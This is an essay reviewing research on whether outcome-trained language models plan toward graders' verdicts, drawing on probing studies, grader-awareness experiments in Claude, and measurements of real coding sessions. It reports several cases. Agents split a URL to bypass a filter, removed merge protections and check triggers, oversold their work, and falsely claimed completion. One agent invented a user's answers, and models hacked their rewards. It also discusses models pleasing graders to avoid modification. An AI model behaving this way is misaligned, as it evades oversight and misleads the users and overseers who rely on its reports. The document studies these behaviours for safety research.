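A model can be sensitive to the grader without planning far ahead. It can produce a gap in quotation mark use just by learning that graders like double quotation marks and writing what graders like. It does not need to represent the verdict it will receive or work out the steps that lead to it. The broken promise involves more foresight, because the agent makes a commitment to get permissions it will use later. But the task lays out that route, and the researchers did not test whether the agent could find a comparable one by itself. Their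 evaluations were mostly short and simple.

The experiments count against a narrow learned habit. A model that always wrote double quotes would show no gap, and one that always finished the task would break its promise under either belief. But a broad habit of doing whatever graders like would produce the same results as pursuing the grader's verdict. Researchers could separate the two only by making the verdict worthless to the model while leaving the grader's preferences unchanged, as experimenters make food worthless to a rat by spoiling it.

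If the model does pursue approval, approval may be its final goal or a means to another one. For example, a model with the goal of avoiding modification has a reason to please any grader that can affect its training. Both kinds of model follow the grader's preferences while the grader has power over them, so they can have identical grader gaps. They would behave differently once the grader's judgement no longer affected any of their other goals.

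Redwood Research suggests that, at first, experiments it calls "honest tests" will probably reveal models that simply aim for reward, whereas models with related aims, such as being deployed, pose different risks. In the discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a commenter argued that the toy task works as such a test, because a model with hidden long-term plans would be foolish to openly ignore a user for a trivial reward when developers could notice and train the behaviour away. On this view, the late o3 checkpoint mostly aims for reward on the current task.

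One of the researchers replied that they could not tell what the model's goal was. It had not yet been through safety training, so it had little reason to think open misbehaviour would count against it. It might also expect, perhaps correctly, that nobody would carry out expensive retraining because of a toy task. And a model that first sought reward for some further purpose could come to seek it as a rule of thumb, without thinking of that purpose each time. The researcher doubted that this particular model was capable enough to pursue a hidden long-term goal coherently, but he worried that people would take loose evidence of reward-seeking as reassurance that a model had no further aim. The commenter still thought the test was informative, even though the model's written reasoning was hard to follow, but agreed that it was unclear how far developers could remove the causes of such misbehaviour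 and not just its visible signs.

Planting different beliefs in two copies of a model could make it easier to test whether the model seeks a grader's approval as a means to something else or for its own sake. One copy could learn that the grader's scores determine future training and deployment, and the other that developers delete the scores unread, with the grader's preferences the same in both. The second copy should seek approval less if approval is only a means, and should keep seeking it otherwise. Højmark and colleagues varied what the grader rewarded, but not the consequences of its scores.

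## What has been found inside networks trained on outcomes?

Changing a model's beliefs about its grader can change its behavior, but this doesn't show whether the model represented the grader's verdict in advance. Researchers can look for that representation in the network's internal activity, using the same kinds of probing and patching that others used to study rhymes. The clearest results come from networks that play games, where a plan for the board is easy to distinguish from a plan for text.

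### Future moves in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves, but the researchers studied the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so they could examine what it stores at a particular square.

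The researchers wanted positions that are hard to solve by rule of thumb. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black captures it, and White delivers checkmate with a rook. For each puzzle, the researchers found a small change to the position that strongly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the network on the original position and copied in its internal activity from the changed position, one square at a time.

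The square where the rook would land on the third move (counting Black's reply as the second) mattered a great deal. Patching the third move's landing square in the tenth layer reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, 61 squares remained. Patching the most influential of these in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

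One attention head often carried information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. Removing this connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values, reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random weights. The network therefore looks ahead, in that it represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one.

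However, this version of Leela learned to reproduce the results of an earlier model's searches, not by outcome-based training. A network can therefore acquire lookahead over board positions by imitating a planner, so finding such lookahead in a language model would not prove that rewards had produced it.

Jenner and colleagues also chose unusually hard positions and did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override lookahead in a chess-playing network.

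### Planned box movements in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no separate component for predicting the effects of its actions, so any such prediction had to develop inside the network during training.

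The researchers trained probes on the network's activity at each square. Some predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square and from which direction, and others predicted whether it would later push a box off the square and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Across the whole grid, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the routes predicted its later behaviour more accurately.

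To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the network's activity to represent the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using probes with random weights.

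| Layer edited | Agent takes the longer walk: plan edit | Random edit | Agent pushes the box the longer way: plan edit | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits often worked too, and their success rates varied widely, so comparing against them is essential. For box movements, the contrast is clearest in the third layer, where the agent usually pushed the box along a worse route because the researchers had rewritten its plan, but still got the box to the target.

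Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies began to benefit reliably from extra computing time only once probes could read the plans well.

Outcome-based training can therefore produce planning over states of an environment. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing boxes on targets or reward, because the two went together in training. With a coding agent, by contrast, a faulty test can separate the intended result from the grader's verdict.

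### From boxes to words

The same may not happen in language models, because they start from text prediction. The Sokoban agent had no text to imitate, so its planning had to come from reinforcement learning. A language model has learned a lot about how people plan before reinforcement learning begins, and even a small base model can plan for later tokens. Reinforcement learning might redirect this planning towards outcomes, make the model use it more often, or leave it mostly unchanged.

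When the Sokoban agent represents a box moving left, it represents a change to the board. A language model acts by producing words, so when a coding agent represents "all tests pass", it may be representing the state of the test suite or the sentence it is about to write, and a probe that detects one will usually detect the other.

The Sokoban network's memory also has the same layout as the board, which helped the researchers know where to look. A software project has no comparable layout to guide the search. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

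### Grader awareness in Claude

Anthropic has looked inside its language models for a representation that their work will be graded, which is simpler than a representation of a plan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, and that this appears to have modest effects on its behaviour. In about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes, the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware of being graded, although neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading.

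Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes a more detailed study of whether the model was aware of a grader. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each coding transcript and used a *natural language autoencoder* to translate the network's activity at each token into a short description. Another model then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. Awareness counted as nominal if the model under study only registered that a grader existed, and as exploitative if it considered how the grader would interpret its actions.

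Anthropic had already classified its coding environments by the risk of "grader hacking", meaning exploiting a model that acts as judge. Grader awareness was more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Exploitative and nominal awareness both increased during training, mainly in those environments, but nominal awareness increased more. This awareness almost never appeared in the model's written output.

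The model may have increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment. But Anthropic had sorted the environments partly by their prompts and objectives, so the model may instead have simply learned to recognise tasks where a judge assesses its conduct, without working out whether it could fool the judge. Anthropic also ran this study on a different version of the model and warns that the final version could give significantly different results.

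The translated descriptions can be wrong, and Anthropic does not treat them as reliable readings of the model's thoughts. It therefore compared them with simpler probes, made by subtracting the network's activity on the sentence "The Assistant is writing code" from its activity on versions of that sentence that mentioned grading. The probe readings were higher in the high-risk environments and, within those environments, higher on transcripts that the translation method had identified. A sparse autoencoder, which separates activity into features, did not detect any grader awareness.

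A transcript from one of Anthropic's safety audits bears more directly on planning. Mythos 5 needed figures from a public web address, but its instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter rejected its first attempt. It wrote that it was checking whether the network was reachable, but its next command split the address into fragments, which would keep the filter from recognising it. The text translated from the model's internal activity at those fragments read "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter".

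There is little reason to break up an address like this except for its effect on the filter, so the model may have been representing that effect as it wrote. But the training text includes code by people evading filters, and this is a single transcript that Anthropic selected. Anthropic also doesn't report changing the representation to see whether the command changed.

### Turning grader awareness down

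Anthropic carried out such an intervention on grader awareness. It used pairs of prompts to find three directions in the network's activity. One pair, for example, compared a plain statement that the Assistant is writing code with a statement that the Assistant is exploiting an AI judge. Anthropic then shifted the activity away from grader awareness while the model worked in high-risk environments, keeping the shift small enough that output quality barely declined.

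The researchers measured three of the model's habits that they believed graders had encouraged: presenting minor decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and declaring that it had followed the user's instructions. All three became less common under the intervention. The reward for the model's behaviour also fell, most when the direction referred specifically to using a style that exploits a judge.

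This is causal evidence that a representation of grading affects what a language model writes. It is weaker than the Sokoban result, where researchers replaced one plan with another and the agent carried out the replacement. Anthropic turned down a general representation of grading, and some mannerisms faded. The same could happen in a model that represented no verdict, if it habitually wrote a certain way during graded exercises or imitated the kind of text it associated with them.

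A more informative intervention would change what the model expects the grader to reward. Anthropic had already made separate directions for grading on correctness and grading on style, which it used to measure awareness. If steering from one towards the other shifted the model's effort to different parts of the work, that would be better evidence that it was aiming for the grader's approval. This test would be the internal counterpart of the experiments that measured the grader gap.

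Anthropic also found that the intervention mainly changed how the model presented its work, rather than the overall content of its solutions or its strategy for implementing them, though it did not quantify other effects. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a representation of the grader guides a choice such as editing a test instead of repairing the program.

The model showed little awareness of grading when Anthropic's staff used it for real work. To see whether this explained differences in behaviour, the company rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use. The three habits became less common, but awareness of grading fell only modestly, so other features of the prompts must also have encouraged the habits.

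### Representing the chance of success

An agent that plans for an outcome could use an estimate of how likely it is to reach it. In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from there:

$$V(h_t)=\mathbb{E}[r\mid h_t]$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far. Leela estimates something similar by design. Alongside its choice of move, the network outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and both outputs draw on the same main network. GRPO, by contrast, doesn't require the model to output a value. A language model trained this way might still develop an internal estimate of its prospects, but only if that helped it choose what to write.

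Even if a probe could predict, halfway through a coding session, whether the tests would pass, this would not show that the agent was aiming for a pass. The probe might be detecting how hard the task looks, which is also useful to a base model because it helps predict whether a programmer's log will end in success.

A better test is to change the estimate and see what the agent does. An agent that relies on the estimate should check its work or try another approach when researchers lower it, and submit more readily when they raise it. Researchers could start with the points at which Venhoff and colleagues prompted a base model to check its work. An agent that checks because its estimate has fallen is planning for an outcome, unlike one that is responding to a familiar phrase.

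### Knowing the environment and aiming at a state of it

A network can also represent the results of its actions without aiming at any of them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must know a good deal about its environment just to be competent at a wide range of goals. Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching a certain state or series of states, and chooses actions to achieve it. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and its rules do not change.

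Let $p$ be the probability that a given action leads from one particular state to another. Suppose the agent can handle goals of up to $n$ steps, with a success rate at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then its choices alone determine an estimate of $p$ that is wrong by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent at goals of up to 101 steps, its choices reveal, to within 0.1, the probability of an event that has a 50% chance of happening. If it maintains that ratio for goals of up to 10,001 steps, its choices reveal the probability to within 0.01.

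In the proof, the agent chooses between incompatible goals. For example, a test might pass on some runs and fail on others. The agent can press one key and win if the test passes at most $k$ times in the next 100 runs, or press another and win if it passes more than $k$ times. A competent agent chooses the more likely result. An observer can estimate how often the test passes by varying $k$ and noting where the agent switches keys.

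The result does not hold for agents that are competent only at goals they must reach with their next action, because even perfect choices by such an agent place no useful limit on the probabilities. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole environment, whereas a coding agent sees only the files it opens. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents with a partial view.

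The theorem can't be used to infer an agent's goal, because the goal is one of its inputs. Richens and colleagues contrast it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from an agent's behaviour and a world model, whereas their theorem recovers the world model from the behaviour and the goal. A network that imitated a versatile engineer well enough would also meet the theorem's conditions, so a network with a world model could still be imitating or could be pursuing goals flexibly. The theorem does count against the idea that a generally competent agent has only a few narrow habits.

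The theorem shows that someone could recover the probabilities by giving the agent many goals, but it does not establish lookahead, because the network may not use a prediction of the future each time it acts. Researchers have to intervene on the prediction to find out whether it does.

### One base model, trained two ways

None of these studies compared the effects of imitation and reward on the same network. A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same programming tasks. One copy would learn to predict recorded solutions that had passed their tests, while the other would write its own solutions and be rewarded when they passed. Researchers would then compare the copies when they succeeded equally often, since a more capable model might predict results better whatever its training objective.

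Researchers would need to look inside each copy after it had chosen an edit but before it ran the test. In the shop example, a probe might detect the delivery charge on a £50 order, the recorded pass or the phrase "all tests pass". The three usually occur together, so researchers would have to create sessions in which they do not. Those sessions could include faulty tests, and test programs that report a pass with a code that means failure in another project.

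Patching would show whether the copies used their predictions. Researchers could take activations from a session where the edit was going to work and insert them into a matched session where it was going to fail. An agent that uses its prediction should then stop looking for another fix. This experiment would change the predicted test result, whereas Nainani and colleagues intervened on planned words. In one of their problems, the model represented "sort" before writing it, and suppressing that representation led to a program that failed its tests.

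| Effect of patching the predicted result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the rewarded copy changes its actions | Rewards gave the prediction a role in choosing actions |
| Both copies change their actions | Imitating successful work is enough |
| The copies describe the result differently but act as before | The prediction serves the text and not the choice of action |
| Neither copy changes, although probes can read the prediction | The information is present but unused at that point |

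If the first two copies differed, a third would help explain why. Wang, Shen and colleagues proved that, for path-finding, rewarding correct answers without a penalty is equivalent to imitating the model's own successes. The rewarded copy might therefore differ only because it learned from different text. To check, researchers could train the third copy to predict the rewarded copy's finished transcripts. If the third copy used predicted results in the same way, learning from those transcripts would be enough to produce the difference, much as Leela acquired lookahead by imitating another system's searches.

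Zhai and colleagues trained a similar pair of search agents, one by reinforcement learning and one on expert solutions. Probing and patching such a pair would be an easy way to begin. But search questions end in a written answer, so programming tasks would better separate a result from the words that describe it.

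## Does outcome-seeking appear outside graded tasks?

Nearly all the evidence for outcome targets comes from scored tasks. On METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not produce a robust estimate of its time horizon. Yet some programmers who use the same model every day say they hardly ever see it cheat. An account of what reasoning models aim at has to explain both observations.

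The blogger nostalgebraist, one of these programmers, argues that a model that always behaved as Sol did on METR's tasks would be nearly useless, because it would keep looking for answer keys that don't exist. In his experience, Sol discusses software design well, writes the code he asks for, and is so reluctant to change existing tests that he often has to push it to delete obsolete ones. He doubts that Sol is persuading him that bad work is good, because his software has users and other contributors who would notice. He also doubts that safeguards are blocking attempts to cheat, because he almost never triggers them.

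He does see faults in Sol that could come from reinforcement learning. It sometimes fails to mention flaws it has probably detected in its work, and it focuses too much on small errors that are easy to check. But he thinks these faults are a different kind of problem from the cheating in tests.

### Reflexes and pursuit

nostalgebraist distinguishes *reward-instilled reflexes*, which are learned habits, from *flexible reward-pursuit*, which adapts to new evidence. His main example of a reflex is Claude Fable 5's style, including its tendency to draw attention to its own good conduct. He suspects that AI judges rewarded such phrases in training, which fits Anthropic's finding that they became rarer when it turned down the model's awareness of grading. The developers presumably hoped that users would like the result. When a user explains that the phrases are annoying, Fable can agree, give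 an accurate account of why they don't work on this user, and then use them again. A model trying to please the user would try something else.

He also imagines a reflex for hacking. If every sandbox (an isolated computer system) used in training had the same weakness, and one command always exploited it, the trained model might start every session with that command, even on machines where it fails. Such a model could never have carried out the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents kept changing their approach.

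Training could produce both kinds of behaviour. If a judge accepts the same stock phrases on every task, a model can use them without working out what the judge will accept each time. But training rewards a model for investigating the details of a computer system when the solution to a hard task depends on them.

As in the tests on animals, a failure to adapt doesn't prove that there is no goal. Fable could be trying to please its user but unable to control its style. There may also be no sharp line between reflexes and the pursuit of a goal. A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay argued that more varied training would produce reflexes that respond to more features of a situation, until they became hard to distinguish from pursuit.

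### Does the task look graded?

nostalgebraist's second claim is that pursuit appears when the context looks like a *graded episode*, a task with a score at the end, like a school exam. In other contexts, the same network behaves more like a helpful colleague. He offers this as a conjecture that researchers could easily test, and says he doesn't know whether it is true.

Graded training tasks may keep a recognisable form, and a model could learn to behave in a particular way whenever it sees that form. The conjecture doesn't require a model to detect safety evaluations, which designers often try to make look like ordinary use and can redesign when models learn to recognise them. Designers of training tasks don't have the same reason to hide the grading, since a model needs some idea of what counts as success.

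His own evidence is informal. When he gives recent Claude models a numerical score to improve, they fixate on it and find solutions that raise the number but miss its purpose. When he removed the score and showed the model the judge's criteria as a guide to what he wanted, the solutions came much closer to what he had in mind, though they may do slightly worse by the original criteria. The task and criteria are nearly the same in both cases, so the presentation seems to matter.

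*Chasing the Public Score* studied a similar situation, in which users supervise coding agents mainly by asking for a better score on a public test file. The agent can see the correct labels in that file. In a preliminary task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the labels within 10 rounds of conversation. This fits the conjecture, but the user's repeated demands for improvement and the opportunity the labels provide could also explain the behavior. To isolate the effect of the score, researchers would have to remove it while keeping the pressure and the labels.

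Other differences between tests and daily work could explain the discrepancy. Graded tasks are often long and unsupervised, whereas users tend to guide their agents every few minutes. They also push models to the limit of their abilities, and Roth and colleagues found more cheating on harder puzzles. One commenter suggested that a model cheats as a last resort, and described how Claude Sonnet 5 became steadily more erratic as it tried for hours to repair a computer's boot sector and failed. Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one feature at a time.

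| Suggested cause | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The task looks graded | Replace the score with a description of what the user wants | Less cheating, even on long and difficult tasks |
| Nobody is supervising | Have a user check in regularly | Less cheating, even when the score stays visible |
| The task is too hard | Give an easier version in the same format | Less cheating, even with a score and no supervision |

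### Apparent success in real work

Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the study of metagaming, disputes the premise that ordinary use is mostly free of cheating. He replied to nostalgebraist that models hack fairly regularly in everyday coding, and that the essay relied too much on one person's experience. nostalgebraist answered that this is consistent with his argument, because he expects different users to see different behaviour, and he also accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants. Schoen thought this claim was much weaker than the one the essay had seemed to make, and complained that it was hard to extract a falsifiable prediction.

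Ryan Greenblatt describes such faults in detail in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed, and the model described the leftover code in its summary as a deliberate choice for compatibility.

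Greenblatt calls this *apparent-success-seeking*, because the model tries to look as if it has done well, possibly at the expense of doing well. He thinks much of it comes from a "kludge of motivations" that worked in training rather than a single coherent aim. He saw outright cheating in well over half of attempts on some very hard kinds of task. He warns that his use is unusual, since he often leaves agents to work alone for long periods on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. He expects closely supervised programming to go much better.

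nostalgebraist classifies these faults as reflexes, because they persist when a user clearly dislikes them. Some of the details look more like pursuit. Greenblatt made Opus 4.5 follow a checklist before it could stop, and the model found one way around it after another. It cited time limits that did not exist, left work "for the future", and skipped the end of the checklist after fixing a few problems. When he required it to output a statement that it had completed everything, it sometimes did so falsely. The excuses changed as he closed off the earlier ones, while the result, an early stop, stayed the same.

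But the model usually told the truth when he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, and a model set on deceiving him would have had every reason to lie. Perhaps it had a strong tendency to quit once a session got long, and produced whatever excuse fit the situation. Researchers could test this by making it harder for the model to look successful if it stops early, for instance by telling it that a reviewer will reject any incomplete work. A model that aims to look successful should then keep going.

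### Measuring ordinary coding sessions

Personal reports can't establish how common these faults are. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, counts two such faults in about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce staff's own work. *Overselling* means telling the user that work is more complete or better tested than the record supports. *Monitor evasion* means weakening a check or review without permission. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a written rubric. The researchers had refined the rubric by reading cases themselves and having GPT-5.6 Sol challenge the severe verdicts.

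| Sessions | Behaviour | Present | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Transluce's own | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Both sides of the dispute can cite these figures. Overselling is common in the public sessions, but much of it is minor, such as listing a menu link as "verified" when the agent could not see the page. Severe cases are rare, and the large gap between the two collections shows how much a user's experience can vary. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit review rules for agents to break. Most of the public sessions used Opus 4.6, so they provide little evidence about Sol or Fable 5, the models nostalgebraist described.

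The individual cases are more useful than the rates for telling habit from outcome-seeking. One agent saved its changes with an option that skips automatic checks, although no check had blocked it and it never mentioned one in its reasoning. Transluce says this looks like boilerplate habit. Another agent could not merge its code into a project's main branch without a reviewer's approval. It removed only the two requirements blocking the merge, merged the code and then restored the protection. A third deleted the trigger for a check that had stopped it from editing files. The second and third agents found out what was blocking them and removed it, which is the kind of adaptation that nostalgebraist associates with graded tasks.

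However, the agents may not have been seeking a grade. Removing a review requirement gets an agent's code merged, so the agent may have been trying only to finish the job. The researchers attribute many of the severe cases to overeagerness, with agents calling a shortcut "pragmatic". Outcome-seeking could therefore be more widespread than grade-seeking. The agents could also have been imitating impatient programmers, who bypass reviews too.

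Another case looks more like text prediction. An agent had to interview a user about a planned product, but its question tool was broken and returned an empty answer 16 times. Each time, the agent invented a choice, attributed it to the user, and saved it in a record of decisions. In most interview transcripts, an answer follows each question, so a model writing likely text might well supply one. An agent seeking a product that suited the user would have had a reason to notice the blank answers, but one seeking only to complete the interview would not.

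### Different graders, different faults

Byrnes, who expects strong reinforcement learning to lead to ruthless behaviour, proposes that each way of scoring a model's output produces its own kind of fault.

| Training | What the training favours | Characteristic fault | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, including imitation of chosen responses | Matching the text | Human vices, such as jealousy and spite | The 2023 Bing chatbot, which tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife |
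| Learning from human preferences | A person's approval | Flattery | GPT-4o |
| RLVR | Passing an automatic check | Ruthlessly satisfying the literal terms of the check | The Hugging Face attack |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another model's approval | Lying and trickery where the judge is easy to fool | Greenblatt's observations |

Developers now seem to use a lot of both RLVR and AI feedback, which reward different behavior. A persuasive summary doesn't improve a model's score on a test suite, but editing a test may improve it a lot. An AI judge can read the summary and may object to the edited test. A model that can tell which kind of grader it faces will therefore get more reward than one that treats them alike. Byrnes expects such a model to behave ruthlessly when a task seems to be checked automatically, and to resort to trickery when another model seems to be judging. If he is right,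 models should oversell their results on hard-to-check work like Greenblatt's.

The classification is less tidy than it looks in the table. People who grade long transcripts often use written criteria much like those given to AI judges. Byrnes also agrees that a model trained purely by imitation could become ruthless if it was trained to predict a ruthless model's transcripts. We therefore can't tell the training method from a fault alone. Byrnes relies on other people's reports of how models behave and makes no claim about the models' underlying motives.

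A commenter also argued that if models pursue reward whenever a task looks graded, they should try to jailbreak the AI judges that assess their character and style by writing text designed to override the judges' instructions. The commenter knew of no reports of this. Models may lack the skill, or stock phrases may already earn nearly the maximum score, but neither explanation has experimental support.

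Even good behaviour in daily use could come from outcome-based training. Another commenter suggested that developers train coding agents on realistic requests with complex criteria. When a model can't predict exactly how its work will be graded, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user would want. Schoen similarly thinks that developers probably reward good software design directly, using AI judges. If so, Sol may still be pursuing approval when it is helpful in design discussions.

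Byrnes's two-faced model could have a single aim, to satisfy whoever grades it, or two separate learned policies and no general aim. In either case, it would edit tests for one grader and write persuasive summaries for another. An unfamiliar kind of grader would help to distinguish the two possibilities. If customers' votes decided the score, a model with the general aim should work out what would win votes, while one with two policies would probably fall back on a method it had already learned.

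### Telling a model that hacking is allowed

Context can also change the meaning of a rewarded action. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, as happened with the models trained on insecure code. Learning to hack rewards can also have this effect. *Inoculation prompting* tries to prevent it by telling the model during training that the behaviour is acceptable, then removing that instruction when the model is in use.

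One such prompt, in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), tells the model that some training environments have faults and shows how a program can exit before its tests run and still appear to pass. One version of the prompt also asks the model to hack whenever it can, saying that this helps developers find weak environments and is "helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tried inoculation prompting on a task in which a model had to write an arithmetic expression but could also tamper with the program that checked it. Two small Qwen models exploited this loophole almost every time during training when the prompt included an instruction pointing to it. They almost completely stopped when the researchers removed the instruction. The researchers concluded that the hacking depended on the prompt and was not deeply internalised.

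A program that exits early earns the same reward whether or not the prompt permits it, so the reward can't account for such a difference. The persona selection model offers a possible explanation, since a hack that someone asked for is only weak evidence of a dishonest character. On this account, what a model learned from predicting text still determines how rewarding one behavior affects its others.

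A simpler explanation is that the model learned to hack only when it saw particular words. Researchers could test this by training another copy with a meaningless phrase in place of the permission, then testing it without the phrase. If this limited the spread of hacking just as well, the model would be responding to a cue rather than to the meaning of the permission. They could also reward hacks under both prompts that permit hacking and prompts that forbid it. If the meaning matters, hacking should spread further after training with the prompts that forbid it.

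How a model learns that hacking is acceptable also seems to matter. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that synthetic document finetuning, which Højmark and colleagues used to plant beliefs about graders, does not inoculate a model against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. A belief learned from documents can evidently change a model's coding style without preventing this misalignment.

Inoculation may also leave the unwanted behaviour in place in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it. A model could then behave well on ordinary requests but misbehave when a request resembles its training. Greenblatt says that inoculation prompting and similar methods have not, in practice, removed the faults he sees.

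### One network, several targets

If a model's aims depend on context, it may be a mistake to ask what it plans for without specifying the context. The same network could plan for a recorded pass on a programming exercise, a working program when a colleague asks for help, and a likely sentence in a story.

An average rate of misconduct can hide a concentration in sessions that look graded. Suppose an agent evades review in 50% of sessions that look graded and 0.4% of the rest. If 3% of sessions look graded, its overall rate is about 1.9%, the same as the rate of severe misconduct that Transluce found in SWE-chat. An agent with a 1.9% chance of evading review in every session would have the same average but be far less dangerous in sessions that look graded. Metagaming has a low rate in ordinary traffic, but it could also be concentrated in those sessions.

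We should also expect outcome-seeking to depend on context in a network that began as a text predictor, because pre-training teaches it to infer what kind of document it is continuing and to write accordingly. Outcome-based training could have taught the network to pursue outcomes flexibly in one kind of context without removing this ability. Continued imitation and flexible pursuit would then be parts of the same process. The network would use associations learned from text to identify its situation, and would plan for an outcome only in some situations.

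Researchers could use the grader gap to test this. They could plant the same beliefs about graders and users in copies of a model, then give each copy the same programming request both as a numbered exercise with tests and as a message from a colleague in the middle of a conversation. If nostalgebraist's conjecture is right, the gap should be much smaller in the conversation. If the gap stayed the same size, the model would still be following the grader's preferences when nothing in its context looked like a test.
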